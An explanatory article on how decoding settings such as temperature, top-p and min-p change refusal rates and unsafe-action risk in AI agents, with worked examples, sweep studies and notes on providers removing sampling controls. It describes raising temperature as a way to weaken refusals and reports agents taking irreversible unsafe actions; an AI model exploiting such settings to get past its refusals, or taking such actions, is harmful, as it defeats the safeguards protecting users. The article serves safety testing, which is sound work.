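# How Decoding Settings Change the Risk of Deployed AI Agents

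## From a model's scores to an agent's actions

A large language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far. Separate software then applies a rule to the scores to choose one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

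The *decoding settings* are everything that determines how the scores become the output. They include the temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is, and any cut-off that removes unlikely tokens. They also include the number of complete outputs that the software draws and the rule for choosing among them. Changing these settings does not change the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produced.

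An *agent* is a language model that works over many steps by calling tools, for example to run a command, edit a file or send a message. An unlucky draw that would only produce a bad reply in a chatbot can make an agent delete a directory, and the agent's later steps build on the result. Safety researchers have been concerned about decoding settings since 2023, when a study found that changing them alone could undo refusals in the open models of the time.

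### Temperature

Researchers call the model's scores *logits*. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, so the software first converts the logits into probabilities with a function called softmax. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, give the version that includes temperature:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes the values add up to 1. At T = 1 the software samples from the model's own distribution. A lower temperature widens the gaps between the scores and favours the most likely tokens. A higher temperature narrows the gaps, and at very high values all tokens become almost equally likely.

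At T = 1, each probability is proportional to exp(zᵢ). Because exp(zᵢ / T) is exp(zᵢ) raised to the power 1/T, anyone who knows the probabilities at T = 1 can calculate those at any other temperature by raising each one to the power 1/T and dividing by the sum of the results.

Suppose someone asks an agent for help with something harmful, and only three tokens have a real chance of coming next. One starts a refusal (probability 0.90 at T = 1), one starts a clarifying question (0.08) and one starts compliance (0.02). At T = 0.5, the exponent 1/T is 2. The squared probabilities are 0.81, 0.0064 and 0.0004, which add up to 0.8168, so the probability of compliance is 0.0004 / 0.8168, or about 0.05%. At T = 1.5, the exponent is 2/3, and the probability of compliance is about 6.2%.

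| Temperature | Refusal | Question | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.2% | 0.8% | 0.05% |
| 1.0 | 90.0% | 8.0% | 2.0% |
| 1.5 | 78.2% | 15.6% | 6.2% |

Refusal remains by far the most likely start at every temperature, and someone who tried the prompt a few times at each might notice no difference. But compliance is about 126 times as likely at T = 1.5 as at T = 0.5. Temperature has its largest proportional effect on rare tokens, and the failures that matter in safety testing are usually rare.

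*Greedy decoding* means always taking the highest-scoring token. It is what T = 0 normally means, since the formula itself would divide by zero. In the example greedy decoding always starts a refusal. (It does not guarantee identical outputs in practice, as the *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warn.)

A low temperature can make an agent less safe, because it raises the probability of whichever token is already most likely. If compliance with a harmful request had a probability of 0.60 and refusal 0.40, greedy decoding would comply every time, while sampling at T = 1 would refuse 40% of the time.

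Whole outputs need not follow the single-token formula either. In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) tested four models on code, mathematics and multiple-choice questions, typically drawing 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. On nearly every question, the model either was always right at T = 0 and got steadily worse as the temperature rose, or was always wrong at T = 0, improved up to some best temperature and then declined. They measured correct answers, not refusals, but safety results can also depart from the formula. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested four small open models on harmful prompts and found that compliance was lowest at T = 1.0, the highest temperature tried. Larsen suggests that the text may have become too incoherent to be useful.

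### Truncation

*Truncation* means removing unlikely tokens before sampling. Holtzman and colleagues argued for it using GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model. Sampling from the full distribution produced incoherent text, which they attributed to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens, each improbable but together sampled too often. Searching for the most probable text avoided the tail but produced repetitive loops.

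*Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) defines three common truncation rules. Each rule selects a set of tokens to keep, and the software then rescales their probabilities to add up to 1.

- **Top-k** keeps the k likeliest tokens. In the example k = 2 removes compliance and k = 3 keeps it. Temperature never changes the order of the tokens, so this holds at every temperature.
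- **Top-p**, also known as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set V of tokens for which Σ pᵢ ≥ p, where the sum runs over V. Take p = 0.95 at T = 1. Refusal alone has 0.90, which falls short. Adding the question brings the total to 0.98, so the set is complete and compliance drops out entirely. After rescaling, refusal has a probability of about 0.918 and the question about 0.082.
- **Min-p** keeps every token for which pᵢ ≥ m × p_max, where p_max is the probability of the likeliest token and m is a fraction that the user sets. With m = 0.05 at T = 1 the threshold is 0.045, and compliance drops out. With m = 0.1 the threshold is 0.09, and the clarifying question goes too.

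This kind of cut-off can reduce a failure rate of one in fifty to zero. It can also raise the failure rate by removing a refusal when refusal is the unlikely token.

The effect of truncation also depends on the temperature and on which is applied first. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024), which introduced min-p, describes an implementation that applies temperature first and truncates afterwards. In that order, top-p of 0.95 stops excluding compliance in the example agent at about T = 1.37. At T = 1.5, refusal and the question together reach only 93.8%, so top-p also keeps compliance, at its full 6.2%. Min-p with m = 0.05 starts to admit compliance earlier, at about T = 1.27. If the software truncated at T = 1 and applied the temperature afterwards, compliance would stay at zero at any temperature. The result therefore can't be determined from a report that gives only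 "top-p 0.95".

Nguyen and colleagues show the same effect with a real model. They had it supply the last word of a sentence saying that a rainbow results from the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something. The probability of "light" was 98.3% at T = 1 and 34.4% at T = 3. At T = 3, top-p raised it only to 38.2% and kept "water" among the candidates, while min-p removed "water" and raised "light" to 80.9%. The choice of rule made little difference at moderate settings but a large one at higher temperatures. On school mathematics problems at T = 0.7, the model Mistral 7B solved 36.1% with top-p and 35.2% with min-p. At T = 1.5, it solved 0.7% with top-p and 18.4% with min-p.

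### From tokens to actions

An agent runs in a loop. At each step, the model reads the task and the record of everything done so far, then generates text that includes a tool call. Software carries out the call and adds the result to the record before the next step. A *run* is one complete attempt at a task. A step can involve hundreds of tokens, each a separate random draw unless decoding is greedy.

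The example simplifies by treating one draw as decisive. Gu, De and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* that token scores rarely correspond one-to-one to actions, since "move left" and "move right", for instance, begin with the same token. An output that opens like a refusal can still end in a tool call that carries out the harmful action.

They told three Gemini models to act as a security patrol and inspect one of four servers, choosing each with equal probability, and repeated the request 1,024 times. If the choices had been equal, an attacker who picked the least-inspected server would have succeeded 75% of the time. The models chose so unevenly that the attacker would have succeeded between 96.6% and 99.9% of the time. In related tests, where models had to draw numbers from a stated distribution, no choice of temperature, top-p or top-k corrected the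 bias. A tester therefore cannot determine an agent's chance of taking an action from its temperature, and has to run the agent repeatedly and count how often it takes that action.

The token arithmetic is still useful as a baseline for long runs. Let q be the chance of a bad action at one step. If all steps are independent and equally risky, the chance of at least one bad action in n steps is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

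If each of 50 steps has the compliance probability from the example, the chance of at least one bad action per run is about 2% at T = 0.5, 64% at T = 1 and 96% at T = 1.5. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the same relation to calculate how long a run can get before its success rate falls to a given level. By their formula, half of all runs would contain a bad action after about 1,400 steps at T = 0.5, 34 at T = 1 and 11 at T = 1.5.

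### Why real steps are not independent

Sinha and colleagues state that this formula assumes a constant error rate, independent steps and no self-correction. Their experiments show that the first two assumptions fail. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best in that experiment, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on.

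Accuracy fell on longer tasks partly because the models' earlier mistakes stayed in their context. The more wrong answers the researchers planted in the history, the lower the accuracy at turn 100. An agent reads the same growing context at every step, so an early mistake becomes part of the input to all later steps. The basic decline on longer tasks did not depend on temperature. The planted errors did not affect Qwen3 models that reason before answering. Such reasoning is now common, so whether the result holds for current agents needs checking.

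Errors also cluster in realistic work. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science. In software engineering, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Some of this gap is probably due to hard tasks, where many steps go wrong for the same reason, rather than to one error causing the next.

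Clustering concentrates errors in fewer runs, so a smaller share of runs contains an error than if the errors were independent. Suppose the software-engineering figures applied equally to every run, so that about 4.8% of steps were wrong over the long term. Independent errors at that rate would affect 91% of 50-step runs, but clustered errors would affect only about 78%. An agent that averages 2% bad actions per step could misbehave at every step in 2% of its runs and never in the others, which would make its per-run risk 2%. It could also misbehave exactly once in every 50-step run, which would make the risk 100%. If its errors were independent, the risk would be 64%. The average rate per step is therefore not enough to determine the per-run risk.

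The formula also ignores that agents sometimes correct themselves. Rahman and colleagues found that agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs after a first mistake. Recovery depended largely on feedback from the environment. Software-engineering agents overlooked their own mistakes in 76% of cases but still solved 72% of the tasks, because failing tests and error messages exposed the mistakes. Computer-use agents usually noticed that something was wrong, yet solved only 19%. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a benchmark set in a persistent survival game, most of the agents likewise recovered eventually from explicit errors, but they struggled without an error signal.

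Without such a signal, a mistake can persist for a long time. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The original fault typically occurred about a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared in the record before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it.

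Recovery helps less with unsafe actions than with ordinary errors. An agent can fix a wrong calculation ten steps later, but it cannot restore a file after deleting the only copy. Rahman and colleagues' safety audit flagged 65 unsafe actions, three quarters of them irreversible, and some occurred in runs counted as solved on the benchmark. For actions like these, the relevant measure is the chance that one ever happens.

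Researchers disagree about whether an agent's error rate rises, falls or stays constant during a task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that the rate is constant, so each agent has a half-life, like a radioactive isotope, measured in the time a human would need for the task. Ord has since withdrawn that view and now thinks the rate falls as a task goes on.

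*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the data behind both positions may be unable to settle the matter. The data pool many tasks, some much harder for the agent than their length suggests. The long tasks that an agent completes tend to be ones that suit it, so the pooled failure rate can appear to fall even if it is constant or rising within every task. Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the rate falls within tasks or only in the pooled data. Zhao applied this method to public data from the evaluator METR. For five frontier models in one release, the results counted against a falling rate, but only under assumptions that cannot be verified from the data. In another release, the answer depended on how METR had obtained the human times. All of this work concerns failure at tasks, and the rate of unsafe actions could behave differently.

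### Choosing among several outputs

Many systems add a second layer that runs the token sampling described above several times instead of using the first output. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) surveys these methods, three of which matter most for agents.

*Best-of-n* means drawing n complete outputs and using the one that a scorer, such as a reward model or a test suite, rates highest. If the scorer doesn't accurately measure what people want, a larger n creates more chances for a bad output to score highest.

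*Reranking* means reordering candidate outputs or actions by the scores a scorer gives them, before the system uses one. Best-of-n is a simple case in which the system keeps only the top candidate.

*Self-consistency voting* means sampling several outputs and using the most common final answer or action. It needs no scorer, only a way to tell when two outputs give the same answer or action.

The effects of temperature and selection depend on each other. Near T = 0 the candidates are almost identical, so the choice between them makes little difference. At higher temperatures rare outputs appear among the candidates more often, and the scorer or the vote determines whether they reach the user. Describing a system's behaviour therefore requires n and the selection rule as well as the temperature.

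### Settings as hidden variables

Decoding settings are *hidden variables* because they affect a test's result but are often missing from the report. Suppose two teams test the example model on the same prompt, the first at T = 0.5 and the second at T = 1.5. The first reports compliance of 0.05% and the second 6.2%. A reader who sees only those figures would conclude that the teams had tested two very different models, or that a later version had become much less safe.

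Decoding settings have also affected capability scores. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) varied temperature and top-p in steps of 0.1 and found that both could shift a model's accuracy substantially, especially on small benchmarks. Earlier papers had often used different values for the same model, so some of the differences they reported may have come from the settings.

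Sometimes testers do not know the values of the settings they used. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) left temperature at each provider's default to observe the models as people use them. This is sensible, but the paper acknowledges that providers may not disclose their defaults and may change them without notice. There seems to be no published count of how many safety reports omit their settings. The software-engineering guidelines treat the model version, its configuration and the date of the study as prerequisites for replication. The date matters because a default can change while the model's name stays the same.

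## Finding out which decoding settings an agent runs with

An agent's decoding settings can come from several places. The company that hosts the model sets defaults, and the agent's own code can override them in each request. The request often passes through an agent framework, a library that builds requests for the developer, and sometimes through a routing service, which forwards it to one of many model hosts. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, often come with a file of default settings. Any of these layers can add, change or drop a value, so a tester has to check each one.

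Finding out an agent's decoding settings became harder in 2026, when Google and Anthropic stopped letting developers set temperature, top-p and top-k on their newer models. The provider now chooses these values.

### Checking each layer

**The provider's default** applies when nobody sends a value. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* lists a default temperature of 1.0, top-p of 0.95 and top-k of 64. For older Claude models, AWS's *Request and Response* lists a default top-p of 0.999 and top-k as disabled. In the earlier three-token example at T = 1, a top-p of 0.95 removes compliance, while 0.999 keeps it at its full 2%. Two models with identical scores would behave differently under these two top-p defaults, even though both testers could truthfully report "default settings".

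**The request** is the easiest layer to check, provided the tester looks at the message that leaves the machine rather than the developer's code, because the framework can make the two differ.

**The framework** may send values that nobody chose. In *Claude newer models throw error when using `temperature` and `top_p`*, a bug report for the website software Drupal, lbesenyei described an error from Claude Sonnet 4.6 on prompts where the user had set neither temperature nor top-k. The proposed fix was to remove the top-k parameter, so the framework had apparently been adding it. A framework can also fail to pass on a value that someone chose. In *Issue with thinking_level Parameter in ChatGoogleGenerativeAI (langchain-google-genai v3.1.0)*, MihoKey tried to set a Gemini 3 model's reasoning to "low" through the LangChain framework and got an error because that version did not recognise the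 field. Part of the difficulty is that providers use different names for the same parameter. TanStack's *sampling options to model options* describes a framework that used to offer one generic setting for maximum output length and relied on guesswork to match it to each provider's equivalent, but now uses the providers' own names.

**The routing service** can add settings to a request or discard them. According to OpenRouter's *Parameters*, this widely used router fills in its own defaults, such as a temperature of 1.0, when a request omits them. Until 22 June 2026, OpenRouter also ignored one of its two settings for reasoning effort on Claude 4.6 and newer models. A team that used that setting in May to compare low effort with high effort would have run the model at the same effort both times.

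The default settings file for an open-weight model is usually named `generation_config.json`, and some serving software loads it automatically. A tester who runs the model can read the file, check whether the software uses it, and log the values at the point of sampling. Running an open-weight model is the only way for someone outside the company that made it to know every setting.

### How Google and Anthropic removed the controls

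Starting with Gemini 3.6 Flash, released on 21 July 2026, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Google tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and top-k from all requests. Its API, the interface through which programs send requests to the model, currently accepts these parameters and ignores them, but will return an error in future model generations. The same rules cover all later Gemini releases, and Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* repeats the instruction. A tester who sends the parameters to a Gemini 4 model should expect an error, and can check with a single request.

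Anthropic has always returned an error for requests that set a non-default temperature, top-p or top-k on Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models. Its *Claude Platform release notes* report that it removed the three parameters from its Python library on 20 August 2026, and that they can also cause an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, its model for fast, high-volume work, launched on 7 October. For the newest models, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit all three. Some older models still accept them, and a November note from Anthropic on watermarking mentions requests that set non-default values on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

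The result of sending a temperature of 0.7 therefore depends on both the model and the route:

| Model and route | Result of sending T = 0.7 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, directly from Anthropic | The API accepts the value |
| Claude Opus 4.7 or later Opus models, directly from Anthropic | The request fails with an error |
| Claude Opus 4.7, through OpenRouter | The request succeeds and the value has no effect |
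| Gemini 3.6 Flash, from Google | The request succeeds and the value has no effect |

A developer who gets an error learns that the setting is unavailable. If the service ignores the value instead, the developer gets a normal reply and has no reason to suspect a problem. The third row shows that a router can cause a value to be silently ignored when the service would otherwise have returned an error.

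The values a provider rejects can also indicate which value is in use. Anthropic rejects every non-default temperature, and AWS's *Claude Fable 5* states that the temperature on Amazon's cloud platform must be 1.0 or unset, so the default for that model is very probably 1.0. The evidence is weaker for top-p, because AWS accepts any value from 0.99 up to but not including 1. For the next version, AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* states that the platform accepts only a top-p of 0.99, and not together with a temperature.

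Even within that narrow range, the exact setting can make a real difference. Suppose refusal has a probability of 0.915, the clarifying question 0.08 and compliance 0.005. The first two add up to 0.995, so a top-p of 0.99 removes compliance and a top-p of 0.999 keeps it. Over 50 independent steps, the chance of at least one bad action would be zero at 0.99 and about 22% at 0.999.

Whether OpenAI lets developers control sampling needs to be checked for each model. A comparison table that developers have circulated lists GPT-5.6 as allowing full control, but it wrongly lists Claude Opus 4.8 the same way, so the reference page for the exact model is better evidence.

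### Reasoning effort and thinking level

Both companies now point developers to a different kind of setting, which controls how much intermediate text, often called thinking, a reasoning model writes before it answers or calls a tool. *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025) introduced Google's version, the *thinking level*, as a control on the maximum depth of the model's thinking. Anthropic's version, *effort*, has five levels from low to max.

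Neither setting replaces temperature. Temperature changes how the software picks a token from a given set of scores, while effort changes how much text the model generates before it acts, and so the context that later scores depend on. Effort can considerably change how an agent behaves. In a coding product, Anthropic saw Claude Fable 5.2 start extra agents to review its own work at the higher effort levels, which its predecessor had not done on the same tasks. Google recommends medium or high thinking for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite as an autonomous agent, because otherwise it may stop using its tools too early.

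Anthropic also changed the number of tokens behind each effort level between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5, so the same level is not equivalent on the two models. The default level is medium on Claude Opus 5.5 and high on Claude Fable 5.2, so an agent that omits the setting moves up one level when its developer switches from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2. Anthropic warns that the request will still succeed and that the change will show only in cost, speed and results. Similarly, a request that omits the thinking setting runs without thinking on Claude Opus 4.8 but with it on Claude Opus 5. A settings record should therefore include the effort level and whether thinking was on, even though neither is strictly a decoding setting.

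The other suggested substitute is prompting, which Anthropic and Google both recommend. Google advises developers who want more consistent output to write explicit rules into the system instruction, the standing text that precedes the user's request. A good instruction can make the desired token much more likely by changing the scores the model assigns to tokens. It doesn't change how a token is then randomly drawn using those scores, and the developer still can't see the settings that control the draw.

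### Reasons and objections

Neither company has explained the change fully. Google's migration instructions give no reason for it. Google had earlier advised developers to leave Gemini 3 at its default temperature of 1.0, and warned that lower values could cause looping. The warning is plausible, given the repetitive loops that Holtzman and colleagues found in GPT-2. But it applies only to low temperatures, so it does not explain why developers should lose control of top-p and top-k or the ability to raise the temperature.

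Anthropic answers one likely complaint by pointing out that a temperature of 0 never guaranteed identical outputs on its earlier models. This is correct, but many developers only wanted less variation, and lowering the temperature did give them that.

The most detailed objection is an open letter on Google's developer forum, *[Constructive Feedback] About Gemini 3.6 API Changes*. Its anonymous author argues that customer-service systems need low temperatures for consistent answers, that researchers need to state exact settings so others can repeat their work, and that safety researchers need to test a model across a range of temperatures. As a compromise, the author suggests a limited range for free users and full control for verified, paying developers. Another developer replied that they were moving to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that still lets developers set both temperature and top-p.

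The letter overstates parts of its case. Its claim that Gemini is the only major API without these controls is based on its mistaken table about Claude, and its assumption that a temperature of 0 guarantees reproducible code is also wrong. Neither mistake affects its point about safety research.

### What the removal does for safety

If a provider tests a model at T = 1.0 and a customer runs it at T = 1.5, the test may be a poor guide to how the customer's agent behaves. Fixing the temperature prevents this mismatch and stops attackers from changing the temperature to weaken refusals. It also means that an outside tester who uses the public API gets the same temperature as other users, as long as the provider treats all requests alike.

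The removal also prevents customers from choosing safer settings, such as a lower temperature to make a rare failure rarer. Whether a lower temperature would help a real agent depends on which action is most likely, but customers have no way to find out.

The loss is larger for outside researchers, who can no longer measure how sensitive a model's refusals are to temperature or raise the temperature to make rare failures appear more often. At T = 1.5, a tester in the three-token example would see a compliant reply about once in 16 attempts, compared with once in 50 at T = 1.0. Such failures would help the tester decide what to investigate, though they would not show the risk at the deployed setting. Both companies have also stopped letting developers write the opening words of the model's reply, which was another way to see how a model continues after an unlikely start.

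The change probably helps a company that tests its own agent through the same API it will use in deployment, because the company has one less setting to get wrong. But it makes independent scrutiny harder, and everyone has to rely on the provider to keep the values constant. Providers could reduce these problems without restoring the controls by publishing the values they apply and announcing any changes. Google Cloud's list of defaults does part of this.

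### Why a logged temperature can mislead

The temperature in a log or a methods section is the value the tester sent, which may differ from the value the provider applied. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, October 2026), a benchmark of whether models give useful advice or only reassurance, shows how the two can differ. Ariel and Laban put 230 scenarios to 18 models "at temperature 0.7", including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

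The reported temperature is probably accurate for some of these models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts non-default values, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came before the Gemini releases that ignore them. For GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-R1, it depends on the rules of the service that ran the model at the time. The single temperature reported for all 18 models is the one requested, so whether it was applied needs to be checked for each model.

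The problem grows when someone extends the benchmark. Ariel and Laban invite others to test new models with their published software at the same settings. Gemini 3.6 Flash would accept the temperature of 0.7 but ignore it. Claude Opus 5 would return an error if the tester called Anthropic directly. Claude Opus 4.7, called through OpenRouter, would answer normally without using the value. The new results would then appear beside the old ones under the label "temperature 0.7", although the newer models had run at their providers' own settings.

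A tester can check whether a service applies the requested temperature by using a prompt to which the model gives one of two single-token answers, about 60% and 40% of the time at T = 1. At T = 0.2, the more common answer should appear about 88% of the time, because 0.6⁵ / (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵) ≈ 0.88. If it still appears in about 60% of 200 requests at T = 0.2, the service is probably ignoring the setting. For models that reason before answering, the temperature also affects the reasoning, so the calculation is less exact, and whether the share changes is more informative than how much it changes.

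The log should also record which model answered. Anthropic offers an option that sends requests refused by its safety classifiers to another model. For Claude Fable 5.2, the permitted substitutes are Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5. When this option is on, a test of Fable's refusals partly measures the substitute.

### A sample settings record

The record below is for an imaginary agent that handles refunds for an online shop. It uses Gemini 3.6 Flash through Google Cloud, and its developer set the temperature to 0.2, hoping for consistent decisions. "Known" means the tester observed the value directly, and "inferred" means it follows from the provider's documents.

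| Setting | Value | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of check | 1 December 2026 | Known | Tester's log |
| Model name | gemini-3.6-flash | Known | Outgoing request |
| Exact model version | – | Unknown | The name carries no date or version number |
| Route | Direct, no router | Known | Outgoing request |
| Temperature sent | 0.2 | Known | Outgoing request |
| Temperature applied | 1.0 | Inferred | Google Cloud lists this default and ignores other values |
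| Top-p applied | 0.95 | Inferred | Same |
| Top-k applied | 64 | Inferred | Same |
| Other truncation, such as min-p | – | Unknown | No published value |
| Order of temperature and truncation | – | Unknown | No published description |
| Thinking level sent | Medium | Known | Outgoing request |
| Thinking level applied | Medium | Inferred | It matches both the request and Google's default |
| Outputs the agent requests per step | 1, with no scorer or vote | Known | Agent's code |
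| Outputs Google draws per request | – | Unknown | No published value |

The two temperature rows are the most useful part of this record because they show that the developer believes the agent runs at 0.2, when it almost certainly runs at 1.0. We don't know whether temperature is applied before or after truncation, but if the temperature is 1.0, the order makes no difference, because dividing the scores by 1 leaves them unchanged. We also don't know how many outputs Google draws, and only Google can supply that number. It could matter much more, since a hidden selection step can change which actions reach the user.

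## Testing refusal at different temperatures

Once a tester knows which settings an agent uses, a *sweep* can show whether they matter for safety. In a sweep, the tester runs the same prompts at several settings and compares the results. For refusals, the steps are:

1. Choose a set of harmful requests and keep it fixed, along with the system instruction and the maximum output length.
2. Choose the temperatures and truncation settings to compare, change one at a time, and include the settings used in deployment.
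3. Draw several outputs for every prompt at every setting, because a single output shows only one random draw.
4. Label each output as a refusal, as compliance or as something in between. Most studies use another language model, called the *judge*, for this step.
5. Report two numbers for each setting. The *average unsafe rate* is the share of all outputs that are unsafe. The *flip rate* is the share of prompts on which repeated samples do not all receive the same label.

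### Why the average can hide a change

A higher temperature makes the most likely response less likely, so the model complies more often on prompts it usually refuses and refuses more often on prompts it usually answers. These changes can cancel out in the average refusal rate, but both raise the flip rate.

Suppose a model under greedy decoding refuses 90 of 100 harmful prompts and complies with the other 10. The average unsafe rate is 10% and the flip rate is zero. Now suppose at T = 1 the model has a 2% chance of complying with each of the 90 prompts it refused and an 80% chance with each of the other 10. The average unsafe rate is then (90 × 0.02 + 10 × 0.80) / 100 = 9.8%, slightly lower than under greedy decoding.

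If p is the chance of compliance on a prompt, the chance that K independent samples do not all get the same label is

1 − pᴷ − (1 − p)ᴷ

With five samples, the chance of a flip is 9.6% for each of the 90 prompts and 67% for each of the 10, so the expected flip rate is about 15%. Someone who saw only the average would conclude that temperature had no effect, although 90 prompts that never failed before can now fail.

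The formula also shows that the flip rate depends on the number of samples. A prompt with a 2% chance of compliance has a 9.6% chance of a flip in five samples and 33% in 20, so flip rates from studies with different sample counts are not comparable. A low flip rate isn't evidence of safety, since a model that always complies has a flip rate of zero.

### Larsen's study of four open models

Larsen took 876 harmful requests from two public benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, and gave each one to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request at four temperatures, with five random seeds per temperature, for a total of 70,080 responses. A seed is the number that starts the sequence of random draws, so each new seed gives a new sample. Top-p and top-k were off. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled every response as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

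The flip rates across the five seeds at each temperature were:

| Temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 4.9% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% | 9.9% |
| 0.7 | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% | 11.3% |
| 1.0 | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% | 12.6% |

The mean flip rate over the four models rose from 7.8% to 19.4%. For Qwen 3 8B, almost all of the increase came between T = 0 and T = 0.3. Full compliance did not rise with the flip rate and was lowest at T = 1, at 3.0% of responses.

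Larsen also defines a stability index for each prompt, which is the share of responses that received the most common label:

SSI = max(n_refuse, n_partial, n_comply) / N

One request for copyrighted content drew 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full ones, so its index is 11/20, or 0.55. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if its index is below 0.8. By that standard, between 6.7% and 12.0% of prompts were unstable, depending on the model, while 18% to 28% flipped at least once in 20 responses. The index distinguishes a prompt with one odd label from one whose labels are almost evenly split. Like the flip rate, it measures consistency, not safety. Gemma 3 12B had the highest mean index but refused least often, at 78.5%, while Qwen 3 8B was less stable but refused 92.5% of the time.

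The models' refusals were least consistent on requests involving copyright. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and found that 89.3% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, compared with 22% of hacking requests, 20% of misinformation requests and none of the 15 self-harm requests. Prompts containing words such as "bomb" or "kill" were somewhat more stable than others, and prompts of several sentences were somewhat less stable. A few ambiguous topics can dominate the overall flip rate, so a tester concerned mainly with weapons or cyberattacks should calculate the rate separately for those categories.

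To estimate how many samples a test needs, Larsen treated the majority label among the five samples at each temperature as correct and checked how often fewer samples gave the same label. For Llama 3.1 8B, one sample matched the majority label 98.7% of the time at T = 0 and 90.3% at T = 1. Three samples matched it 97.4% of the time at T = 0.3 and 94.8% at T = 1. Larsen recommends one sample at T = 0, three at low temperatures, more at higher temperatures, and ten when a test pools several temperatures.

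These sample counts are too low for many safety purposes. If a model complies with a prompt once in five tries, the majority label is "refusal", so a test that misses the compliance counts as correct. The result also does not show that five samples are enough at T = 1, because five samples match themselves by definition. Finding rare failures can take thousands of samples per prompt; *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) drew 10,000.

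### What other sweeps found

A larger study supports Larsen's main result. *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) tested nine models at six temperatures from 0 to 1.0 and collected about 322,000 responses. It also varied quantization (storing a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory). At temperature 1.0, the flip rate reached 53.0% among the more vulnerable models, even where the average attack success rate changed only modestly.

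Quantization mattered less than temperature. Storing the weights in 4 bits left attack success unchanged or lower for seven of the nine models. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, the weakest model at the start, whose attack success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Prasad and Pal also found that the combined effect of quantization and temperature was mostly smaller than the sum of their separate effects. A team that runs a quantized model still needs to test it, but these results give no general reason to expect extra harm from the combination.

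Studies of the average unsafe rate disagree more. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model and a Mistral model on ordinary question-and-answer data, then tested them on 440 unsafe requests at T = 0 and T = 0.7. The Llama versions were always more harmful on average at T = 0.7, but temperature had no discernible effect on the Mistral versions. Even for Llama, the ranges overlapped so much that a researcher who had trained only one copy could have reached the opposite conclusion. After four passes through one dataset, the share of requests fulfilled at T = 0.7 varied from 0.73 to 0.82 when only the training seed changed.

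*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer tendency for attack success to rise with temperature. The paper tested two reasoning models, trained with its proposed safety method, PreSafe, across a range of decoding settings. Attack success also tended to rise with top-p and top-k, but temperature had the largest effect, especially above 0.8 on WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests.

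In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) found that the unsafe rate of a version of the open model OLMo 3 7B barely changed up to T = 1.0. At top-p 0.9, it stayed between 3.0% and 3.9% on one benchmark and between 5.2% and 6.0% on another. Replacing top-p with top-k of 50 or min-p of 0.1 at T = 1.0 made little difference. At T = 1.3, the two rates rose to 8.3% and 14.1%.

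The choice of prompts may explain part of the disagreement. If a model has a 0.01% chance of complying with a plain harmful request at T = 1, the single-token formula gives 0.2% at T = 1.5, which a benchmark of a few hundred prompts would probably miss. If disguising the request raises the chance at T = 1 to 20%, the formula gives 28% at T = 1.5, an increase that is easy to detect. A tester who uses only plain requests could conclude that raising the temperature is harmless, even though it matters a good deal for requests near the boundary between refusal and compliance.

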